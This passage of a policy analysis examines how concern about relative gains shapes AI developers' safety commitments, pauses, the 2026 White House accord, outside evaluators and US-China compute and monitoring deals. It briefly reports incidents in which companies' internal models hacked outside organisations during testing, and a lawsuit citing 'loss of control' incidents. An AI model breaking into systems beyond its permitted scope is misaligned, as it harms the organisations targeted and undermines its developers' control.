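| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model like its own | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
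| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic does not promise to delay if a competitor is close behind and careless, which is when a shared standard would matter most. Its promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. Its working test for these is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

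The first promise resembles how the leading team behaves in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where the leader chooses more safety the further it is ahead. The second promise, to show restraint if the others do, is what a player in an assurance game would offer. However, Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

The third promise comes closest to a relative-gains clause because it compares Anthropic's cost with the competitor's. A company with a k of zero would consider only whether the safeguard was worth the cost to itself. Still, "comparable cost" may just be a rough test of whether the safeguard is affordable.

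Dropping the pause pledge is weak evidence of a positive k. A developer that pauses alone may lose customers, which is an absolute loss, and Anthropic says it worries that the world would become less safe. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a further reason for dropping the pledge. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, still contains an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

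Other companies' policies take rivals into account in different ways. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 said that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Under Meta's framework of the same month, the company assessed whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A rival's release could change that assessment, because a model adds less danger if people can already get an equally dangerous one elsewhere.

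OpenAI's clause has the advantage that a release is easy to observe, whereas Anthropic has to estimate what competitors will soon have. But if several companies have clauses like OpenAI's, one careless release could weaken safeguards at all of them. The clauses limit this weakening by requiring each company to stay more protective than the careless developer.

### Pauses that companies made alone

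In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their internal models had hacked other organisations. Both companies paused training on new models and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Axios reported in August that OpenAI had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning meant for deployment. Nothing in these accounts suggests that either company made its pause conditional on a competitor pausing too.

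A company may pause after an accident out of ordinary self-interest. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause saves a company 3 in expected damage, sets its progress back by 2 and gives a rival an advantage worth 2. The company gains 1 and the rival gains 2, so under Grieco's formula the pause is worth 1 − k, and the company makes it if k is below 1. If two companies pause in the same summer, each gives the other less of an advantage. A short pause after an accident therefore puts only a loose upper limit on k.

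Anthropic's later restraint is more informative because it did not simply follow an accident. The company postponed pre-training its next model by more than six weeks, as Mynavi News reported. It also began limiting how quickly it uses a new model to build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a 14-day version of this "speed limit" already in use at Anthropic, whereas Amodei wants everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference roughly indicates how much of Anthropic's restraint depends on its rivals, although Amodei calls the company's voluntary measures first steps and may lengthen the wait.

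Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. If so, its k can't be very high, but as Anthropic's CEO he isn't a neutral source. thezvi thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the short term, and sometimes doesn't.

### From an open letter to an accord

In June 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads the company's research institute, said a coordinated pause would require developers to verify that global rivals had stopped or slowed. Developers would also have to verify that no bad actor could use the slowdown to "jump ahead in secret" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Their concern is a breakout, which better monitoring could at least partly address.

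In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no company or country can slow down alone. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken with many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of slowing down later. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Supporting such an option puts a company at little disadvantage, because its position relative to competitors stays the same until someone uses the option.

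Amodei's September essay was more specific. Each of its three steps needs the consent of more parties than the one before:

1. Frontier developers give embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
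3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Altman replied that OpenAI would "do the same" on evaluators, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also agreed with Amodei, but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Withholding a model reduces misuse by customers, but it does not stop a model from breaking into outside systems during testing, which had happened that summer.

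Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. ETV Bharat reported in September that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. His objection fits the relative-gains account, since a company that is behind has reason to oppose a rule that would preserve the current ranking. But Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, Musk's company and Google DeepMind were behind too. Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis still supported Amodei, though praising his essay did not commit them to the terms of a rule.

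On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, it asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
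- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

The companies' commitment does not depend on what their rivals do. They accepted the controls "regardless of whether this is required of companies", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it sets no limit on the pace of development. It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

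These omissions probably made the accord easier to sign. Each company can choose its own auditor and largely decide how much to spend, so none has to accept a cost that its rivals avoid. This also lets the least careful company spend the least. Zuckerberg signed and called the accord a significant positive step, which suggests that he objected to a common pace rather than to audits. Microsoft's leaders and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign.

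### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outside evaluators access, on different terms. The table draws on Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), ITPro, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | Announced 15 October | Signed 16 November |
| Evaluators | Six staff of the non-profit METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
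| Access | Similar to that of its own risk staff, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | What each assessment needs, which may include source code, training data and unfinished versions of models |
| Publication | METR needs no approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |

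METR may also say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI linked it to the White House accord, which calls for much less.

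METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, which brings them slightly closer to an older proposal. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four schemes for pausing when a model fails safety tests: a voluntary one backed by public pressure, an agreement among developers, a single auditor for several developers, and a legal requirement. Under the single-auditor scheme, all participating developers pause if any model fails. OpenAI and Anthropic have not promised to pause if METR finds a problem in either company's models. A shared evaluator could help each company trust the other, but it also learns both companies' secrets.

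Rivals must also trust the evaluator. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years. A competitor might reasonably want to choose its own evaluator, though these ties do not show that either one is biased.

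### How companies differ from states

Companies can reduce relative gains in ways that states cannot. In the earlier example, a safety rule gave two parties gains of 4 and 8, and a transfer of 2 from the second to the first made them equal. Two companies could write that transfer into a contract, for instance as a licence fee or a share of profits, and a court could enforce it, so the company that is behind would not have to rely on the leader's goodwill. A court could also award damages for cheating, although money would be poor compensation if the cheater had gained a decisive lead.

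The obstacle to joint restraint is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit competition. If the leading developers agreed to train less or release later, customers would get fewer products, and the companies would have to show that the agreement did more than protect their profits. Sharing profits would make the agreement harder to defend, because a company that receives part of its rival's earnings has less reason to compete. So the terms that would do most to remove relative-gains concerns, such as profit sharing, are also among those a court is most likely to object to.

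Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is understandable, since a safety pact could delay a product just as a cartel could. An exemption limited to incident reports, safety research and testing methods would be easier to defend than one that also covered release dates or training budgets.

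A regulator can avoid much of this problem by binding every developer at once, without asking them to agree among themselves. Amodei, quoted in The American Conservative, considers this the most effective way to pace development because it covers companies that would not cooperate voluntarily. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants voluntary standards in the meantime, because laws take time. Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, according to the Center for American Progress.

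The same rule can burden small companies more than large ones. A $5 million audit would barely affect a company with billions in revenue but would use up a tenth of a start-up's $50 million budget. The American Conservative therefore expects regulation to help Anthropic and other established companies against newcomers. Anthropic says that regulators should spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Applying rules only to training runs above a certain size would largely achieve this, although it could encourage developers to stay just below the threshold.

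### American rivals and China

American developers compete with each other and, less directly, with Chinese ones. The domestic race probably puts more pressure on their everyday decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to many of the same customers, and both are preparing to go public. Prothom Alo notes that each new capability can help justify a higher valuation. Karpf (2026) adds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic's chief executive is proposing limits on a race his company currently leads. An equal delay for everyone would tend to preserve that lead.

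Armstrong and colleagues' model can illustrate how much a domestic rule might improve safety. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity between them. Suppose the leading American company is one month ahead of another American company and six months ahead of the best Chinese one. If a rule stops all American companies from cutting corners, only the Chinese company still limits the leader's safety level. That level can then be six times as high, up to the maximum, or three times as high if enmity towards the Chinese company is twice that towards the other American company. The one-month lead is invented, but six months is close to ChinaTalk's estimate.

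Amodei's case for pacing depends on the American lead over China. He argues that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". To protect that lead, he would restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, guard against the theft of models, and stop Chinese developers from training on American models' outputs without permission. ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion and argues that it strengthens the case for American regulation even without an agreement with China. It adds that the revenue American companies lost would not necessarily go to Chinese ones.

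These estimates could be wrong, and a government that expected a decisive lead might not want to risk any of it. Amodei's plan may also make his third step harder, because it asks China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricts China's access to chips. Beijing may demand relief from those restrictions in return. Parekh writes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed Amodei on China all year. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in selling more chips in China.

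Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the opposing view on 8 September, saying that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress. Even if domestic competition hurries the companies more, competition with China gives Washington a reason not to use the regulatory power that could slow them all at once.

Amodei's proposals for legislation could provide better evidence of what the companies want. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, according to Parekh. If Congress drafted a bill with fixed limits, each company would have to decide whether to support it, and its lobbyists would probably ask for changes. If a company accepted a costly limit on everyone but opposed a cheaper one that favoured a competitor, its choice would reveal more about its k, the weight it gives to relative gains, than any reply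 to Amodei's essay.

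## Whether the gains from frontier AI can be divided

Several of the remedies so far require one party to give up part of its gain to compensate the other. This is fairly simple if the gain is money, but frontier AI offers at least three kinds of gain, and some are much harder to share:

- Safety is a lower risk of catastrophe. Both parties get it whether or not they paid for it, so they have nothing to divide.
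- Commercial and scientific benefits include revenue, new drugs and cheaper research. The parties can split these in almost any proportion through payments, licences or access.
- Control is military or political power over others. One party's gain is the other's loss, and if a lead is decisive, only one of them can have it.

Suppose a rule gives two parties 10 each in safety and 6 each in commercial benefits, but shifts control worth 2 from party i to party j. Then i gains 14 and j gains 18, so j can close the gap by paying i 2 out of its commercial benefits. If the shift is worth 8 instead, i gains 8 and j gains 24. Closing that gap would take a payment of 8, but j has only 6 in commercial benefits to share. Under Grieco's formula, i refuses the rule without a payment if k, its sensitivity to gaps in gains, is above 0.5. A payment of 6 still raises that threshold to 3.5.

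Compensation can ease much of the concern about relative gains if the commercial benefits are large compared with the control at stake. Whether it works also depends on whether party i can trust party j to pay once j is stronger.

### An indivisible prize or an unreliable promise

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight when a settlement would spare both of them death and destruction. One answer is that they want something they cannot split, such as the right to choose which prince sits on the throne of Spain. Fearon accepts the logic but finds this explanation less compelling than others. Most disputes involve several issues, so states can compensate the loser or link the disputed issue to another. In principle, they could also take turns or draw lots. When an issue does seem indivisible, he suspects that domestic politics or something similar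 has made it so.

Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that indivisibility is not a separate explanation for war. Suppose A and B could fight over an indivisible territory worth 1. A would win with probability p, and fighting would destroy a fraction d of the territory's value. Fighting is then worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. Drawing lots with the same odds is worth p to A and 1 − p to B, so both prefer it. For example, if two evenly matched AI developers race for control worth 20, with a 40% chance that the race leaves both with nothing, racing is worth 6 to each, while a fair draw is worth 10.

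No government would settle its security by drawing lots, mainly because it could not rely on the result. The loser would have to stop training and let the winner take control, even though it could still race. If the winner had promised the loser anything in return, nobody could make it keep that promise. Powell compares such a draw to arbitration, which saves both sides the cost of a trial but is of little use if the loser can ignore the ruling and go to court. There is a deal that both sides prefer, but they can't commit to it. If the same problem prevents rivals from sharing the gains from AI, negotiators should look for ways to make promises harder to break.

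Powell also works out when such promises fail. Suppose one state's chance of winning a war will soon rise by Δ. To stop its rival from attacking while it is still weak, it must promise the rival a generous share later, but once it is stronger it will want to take that share back. If both states care enough about the future, the rival prefers to fight now when

Δ(1 − d) > d

If fighting destroys 10% of what is at stake, a shift of more than 11 percentage points is enough to cause a war. At 20% it takes more than 25 points, and at 40% more than 67. If fighting destroys at least half, no shift is large enough. The speed of the shift also matters. When fighting destroys 20%, a 40-point shift is enough if it happens in one step, but not if it happens in four steps of 10 points, because the states can adjust their bargain after each step.

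Powell's argument covers any inefficient use of power that secures a share of the gains, so sabotage or an all-out race could play the role of fighting in AI. A decisive lead is an extreme case of a large, rapid shift in power. An agreement could cause a smaller shift if it helped a follower catch up quickly, so an agreement that shifts power gradually should be easier to negotiate.

Powell shows that even when the balance between states is stable, they may prefer to fight if deterring a rival forever costs more than trying to eliminate the threat. For example, if inspections and spare data centres cost a government 1 unit a year for 20 years, it may prefer a confrontation that it expects to cost 10 units.

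### How long a lead lasts

Control is much easier to share if rivals soon match the leader's capabilities. Recent estimates of how far rivals lag mostly compare closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The best open-weight models come mainly from Chinese developers, so the lag between the two groups is a rough guide to the gap between the United States and China.

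Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its general index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These scores are imprecise enough that the likely ranges for the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 (148 to 159), and GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2 (155 to 166), overlap.

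The British government's AI Security Institute compared the hacking skills of open-weight and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, it matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier.

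Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer estimates for cyber skills and for a test of visual reasoning based on photographs of furniture assembly.

| Published | Skill tested | How far open-weight models trailed | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 | UK AISI |
| September 2026 | Visual reasoning | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
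| October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

The later figures are higher, but they come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap is growing. All the figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for as easily, and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that estimate, a measured gap of four months would really be nearly eight.

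Even eight months is a short monopoly. The commercial advantage may not last much longer, because followers' models can also be cheaper. UK AISI estimates that one long run of its simulated attack costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the Anthropic models that performed similarly.

A lead of a few months could still be decisive if the leader could use it in time. Closed models may also have pulled further ahead in cyber skills. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps that UK AISI had seen, and the institute warns that its lag estimates don't predict whether open-weight models will match them. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, performed "significantly below" the newest frontier models in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Comparing release dates can also understate a lead. If the leader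 uses a model in-house for three months before releasing it, and the follower releases its own at once, a six-month gap between releases means a nine-month gap in capability.

UK AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so a model's success against them does not show that it could disable another country's military. Restricting the best models also does not give their owners a monopoly on cyberattacks, because models behind the frontier can do serious damage too. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

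AI that speeds up AI research is a stronger reason to think a short lead could be decisive. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when it builds a model that doubles its speed of research. The follower builds an equivalent model six months later. By then the leader has made as much progress as would have taken a year at the old speed, so the gap in capability has doubled. If the follower then doubles its speed too, it is still six months behind, and a chart of lags in months would show no change.

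The lag data are good evidence against a lasting monopoly, but weaker evidence against a brief period of dominance. A government may refuse a deal even if it thinks such a period is unlikely. If it sees a 10% chance of losing 100, the expected loss of 10 cancels the whole safety benefit in the first example.

### Ways to divide the gains

A compute ratio would fix each party's share of the chips for frontier training, much as the naval treaty fixed shares of tonnage. It would transfer nothing directly, but it would limit how much capability each side can build. Chips are convenient to count because few companies make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, while controlled nuclear goods have 6 to 59 manufacturers each.

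But a given ratio of chips doesn't produce the same ratio of power. The roughly 16-fold American advantage in computing power has come with a lead of only months, so it is hard to predict how a 3-to-1 ratio would change that lead. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms would continue to improve models under a compute limit. The side with the better researchers could therefore pull ahead while both sides complied.

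The parties could instead try to preserve the existing lead by slowing down equally. This should appeal to the leader because it transfers nothing to the follower, but the follower gives up its chance to catch up and will probably want something in return. In Gan's model of a pause, the leader has a reason to offer something, since insisting on a larger share of control shortens the time the pause can hold. Keeping a lead constant is also difficult. If both sides have the same compute ceiling, the leader reaches it first and the follower then catches up. To preserve a seven-month lead, the treaty would have to raise the follower's ceiling seven months after the leader's, and few governments would want to sign such a visibly unequal rule.

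Another option is to offer chips in return for restraint. Belfield proposes an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would both monitor safeguards and share benefits. Only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips. Countries that lack chips would value this offer, but it would narrow a lead that the supplier may want to keep. Each side would also have to trust the other, because a buyer could keep the chips and abandon the safeguards, and a supplier could stop deliveries once the buyer depended on them. Small, regular deliveries would reduce what either could gain by cheating at any one time. Belfield also proposes a joint AI project for the United States and its allies. The project would leave agreements with adversaries to its final phase, so at first it would do little about the most important rivalry.

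Access to models raises a similar problem. A developer can easily cut off a customer who uses a model on its servers, which reassures the developer but makes the access worth less to a rival government. If the developer releases the model's weights instead, the rival can count on keeping them, but UK AISI notes that the developer can never take them back.

Revenue sharing transfers only money. Under a windfall clause, an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. The promise costs little at first because the company will probably never have to pay. Its effect on relative gains depends on who gets the money. In the earlier example with gains of 4 and 8, a payment of 2 from party j to party i makes them equal. If j instead gives the money to poor countries that i does not compare itself with, j must give away 4 to equalize their gains at 4 each.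 A windfall clause meant to benefit humanity could therefore reduce a rival's concern about relative gains, but it would require a larger payment. Enforcement is a bigger problem because a winner with a decisive lead might be able to ignore the courts.

Some newer proposals would share control itself. Finke describes a 2025 proposal for a globally monitored project in which countries would develop advanced AI models together, while limits would still apply to everyone outside it. No member would need to fear another's lead, at least in what the project built. But Finke warns that the project could become more powerful than any single member country. And if the treaty's limits could be relaxed only if a particular country took part, that country could keep them in force by staying out.

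Finke also mentions proposals that would address the commitment problem more directly. Each party would hold a key to the others' AI infrastructure and could halt their development by withholding it. A party that fell behind could then still retaliate, which a decisive lead would otherwise prevent. But a party could also use its key for extortion, and a rival might secretly build data centres that run without a key. Finke assumes that no such system is in place when making recommendations.

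### Who leads when restraint ends

An agreement can divide the gains well for years and still give one party the lead when it expires. Finke reviewed the termination terms of earlier arms and environmental treaties and found that they mainly set rules for members that wanted to leave. None specified criteria for ending the treaty altogether.

Finke recommends a five-year term for an agreement that limits training compute. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, which would need the parties' acceptance. If the parties couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it.

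Finke does not work out which member would be ahead afterwards, but that could depend on the terms for relaxing the limits. Suppose the five years bring both sides to the same level, and the leader still has 16 times as much compute. If the limits end at once, the leader can use 16 times as much compute as the follower in a two-month training run. Suppose instead that the limits rise in steps, as Finke envisages, and that each new ceiling equals the compute the follower can use in two months. The leader can finish a run of that size in about four days, but then has to wait for the next step. It still finishes first every time, but the follower is never more than two months behind.

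Finke warns that developers who expect the limits to expire can also spend the final months preparing. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt data centre is 12 months. A member that secretly finished one before giving notice could start using it four months later, while a rival that began building when notice was given would have to wait another eight months.

Finke chose a notice period that would give members time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to build a frontier data centre, since the fastest construction so far took about four months. But a withdrawal prompted by an outsider also changes the balance between members. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, its agreement with Moscow to limit missile defences, citing possible attacks by terrorists and "rogue" states. Its withdrawal also ended the treaty's limits on American defences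 against Russia.

Bargaining power also depends on what happens to the limits if the members can't agree. If the limits end, the party best placed to restart can refuse every proposal and wait. If they continue, the party that benefits from them can do the same. Even an apparently neutral test for relaxing the limits could be manipulated. Finke considers relaxing them after a period without AI incidents, but notes that someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an incident.

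### When safety research helps a rival catch up

Safety research seems the easiest gain to share, because one country can use a method without leaving less of it for another. But the same method may also make a rival's models more capable. Suppose a shared method gives both countries a safety benefit of 4 and also gives the follower a capability gain of 2. The leader gains 4 and the follower 6, so the leader refuses if its k is above 2. If the follower's capability gain is 8 instead, the leader refuses if its k is above 0.5.

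RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes several ways that AI safety work can serve other purposes. Developers use human ratings to train models to behave well, but the same technique can train models to follow Communist Party ideology. A test of hacking ability can help a developer improve that ability. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers who are short of chips. Safer models are also easier to use in important civilian and military systems, so better safety can make a country a stronger competitor even if its models are no more capable.

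RAND compares the problem with permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that early versions were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. The United States did not share the technology with Pakistan, partly because officials feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. Some AI safety methods also make a model more useful, and the comparison fits these less well because a permissive action link doesn't make a bomb more powerful.

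Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of research against four risks: cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose national secrets, or give a rival a chance for sabotage. They consider the first two areas in this table more suitable for cooperation than the others, but don't rule out any of the four.

| Area | Effect on capabilities | Main remaining risk |
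| --- | --- | --- |
| Methods of verification | Usually small, since they check claims about a system rather than improve it | Exposed hardware details or hidden back doors |
| Shared protocols | Small, since they mostly record what all sides already know | Countries may shape standards to suit themselves |
| Shared infrastructure | Possibly large, since the same computers and software can train stronger models | Misuse or tampering |
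| Evaluations | Mixed, since ways of drawing out a model's full ability can also improve it | Exposed secrets, for example about cyber defences |

These are reasoned judgements rather than measurements, and the risk varies within each area. Sharing a test for false or biased answers, for example, carries less risk than sharing one for cyberattacks. Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the benefits of the four areas, so the safest area for cooperation may not be the most useful.

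RAND is more cautious and suggests that the United States may do better to avoid technical cooperation with China altogether, favouring cooperation on topics such as risk management and incident reporting. One objection is that skilled Chinese researchers will discover most of the same methods anyway, and the short lags of Chinese models on tests support this. RAND partly accepts the objection but replies that even a few months' delay could matter if AI progress becomes much faster.

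The leader would find an exchange easier to accept if the leader also learned something. RAND thinks China could offer useful experience with incident reporting, which all three of its AI regulations required in some form as of January 2025. In the example above, if the United States gained 2 from that experience and the follower's capability gain stayed at 2, both countries would gain 6, and neither would have a relative-gains objection.

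## Whether compliance with a training standard can be monitored

Most ways of dividing the gains from frontier AI require the parties to measure them. A compute ratio is of little use if nobody can count the chips, and a party can't claim compensation for a gap unless it can show that the gap exists. Monitoring therefore affects relative-gains concerns even if nobody cheats.

Suppose a party loses k for each unit it falls behind its rival but gets nothing extra from being ahead. It expects to gain 4 from a safety standard, while its rival is equally likely to gain 2 or 6. The average gap is zero, but the party has a 50% chance of ending up 2 behind, so it values the standard at 4 − k and refuses if k is above 4. If inspectors can measure the gap, and whoever is ahead must transfer half of it to the other, the party gets 3 or 5 and is never behind. It then values the standard at 4 regardless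 of k.

A party also needs to know how soon its rival could pull ahead. In Gan's model of a pause, a party has less time to respond as its rival installs more chips, even if the rival breaks no rule. Monitoring can measure relative gains, but it can also create them, because what inspectors learn can be valuable in itself.

### When transparency is dangerous

Arms control agreements are rare, even though they would save both sides money and a state can prove its compliance by giving inspectors unrestricted access. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security, in which inspections thorough enough to reassure one side may reveal enough to endanger the other.

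In their model, state B could arm in secret and state A wants to prevent it. In a "closed deal", A relies on its own spies and satellites. In an "open deal", B also admits inspectors or helps A in other ways. A closed deal is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − c

Here λ is the chance that B's secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that A detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the deal's total savings for the two states, which is the most A can offer B for complying. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than after being caught. The effort costs c, and δ is the weight B gives to the next period. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

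Suppose S = 20, G = 60, c = 1 and δ = 0.99. A must be able to detect at least 17% of unfinished efforts if B has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, and at least 44% if B's chance is 20%. AI that made secret research succeed sooner would also raise the detection rate A needs.

An open deal similarly requires a minimum level of openness to detect violations, but it also has a maximum. Above that maximum, A would rather use what it has learned to attack B or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no inspection system can satisfy both states.

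One encouraging result is that some deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing of military value, however large or sudden the advantage from cheating. The inspecting state would detect a breach immediately and be no worse off than without an agreement. This may not fully apply to an AI pause, because a leader that paused would need time to restart and could be worse off than if it had never stopped.

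Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three sets of negotiations:

- Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes was in charge of his personal security too. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he had weapons to hide.
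- Between the world wars, the great powers could limit battleships without inspections. They could not do the same for armies and air forces, because it was too hard to distinguish civilian factories and aircraft from military ones. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown France how low British military stocks were.
- In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then decided that it couldn't accept them at its own sites. The two superpowers later agreed on narrower inspections. American negotiators also devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, without revealing the details of other missiles.

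The missile talks are probably the best evidence, because the rivals and the weapons stayed the same while the inspections changed, although the Soviet leadership had changed too. Captured recordings of Saddam's meetings support the Iraqi case, but nobody can know whether safer inspections would have prevented the 2003 war.

### Data centres and model weights

A large data centre is about as hard to hide as a battleship under construction. It is harder to tell what the data centre is being used for, because the same chips can train a new model or serve customers, much as an interwar factory could build airliners or bombers. AI therefore resembles both the battleships that interwar governments managed to limit and the bombers that they did not.

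The danger of an inspection depends on what it reveals besides compliance. A chip count shows how much compute a party has, but not how the party uses it. Training code shows a developer's methods. A model's weights are even more sensitive, because anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model.

Identical inspections can therefore have unequal effects. Suppose a standard gives each side a safety benefit of 6, and inspections expose secrets worth 3 on the leader's side and 1 on the follower's. If each side gains what the other loses, the leader ends up with 6 − 3 + 1 = 4 and the follower with 6 − 1 + 3 = 8, so the leader refuses if its k is above 1. Coe and Vaynman also expect inspections to be riskier for states that keep more secrets or whose military runs the sites. An American company might therefore lose more commercial secrets, while the Chinese government might worry more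 about political and military ones.

One remedy is a third party that sees everything but reports only whether a state is complying. This works only if both sides trust the third party. Better technology does not always help, because it can also make espionage more effective, as Vaynman argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021).

### What inspectors could check

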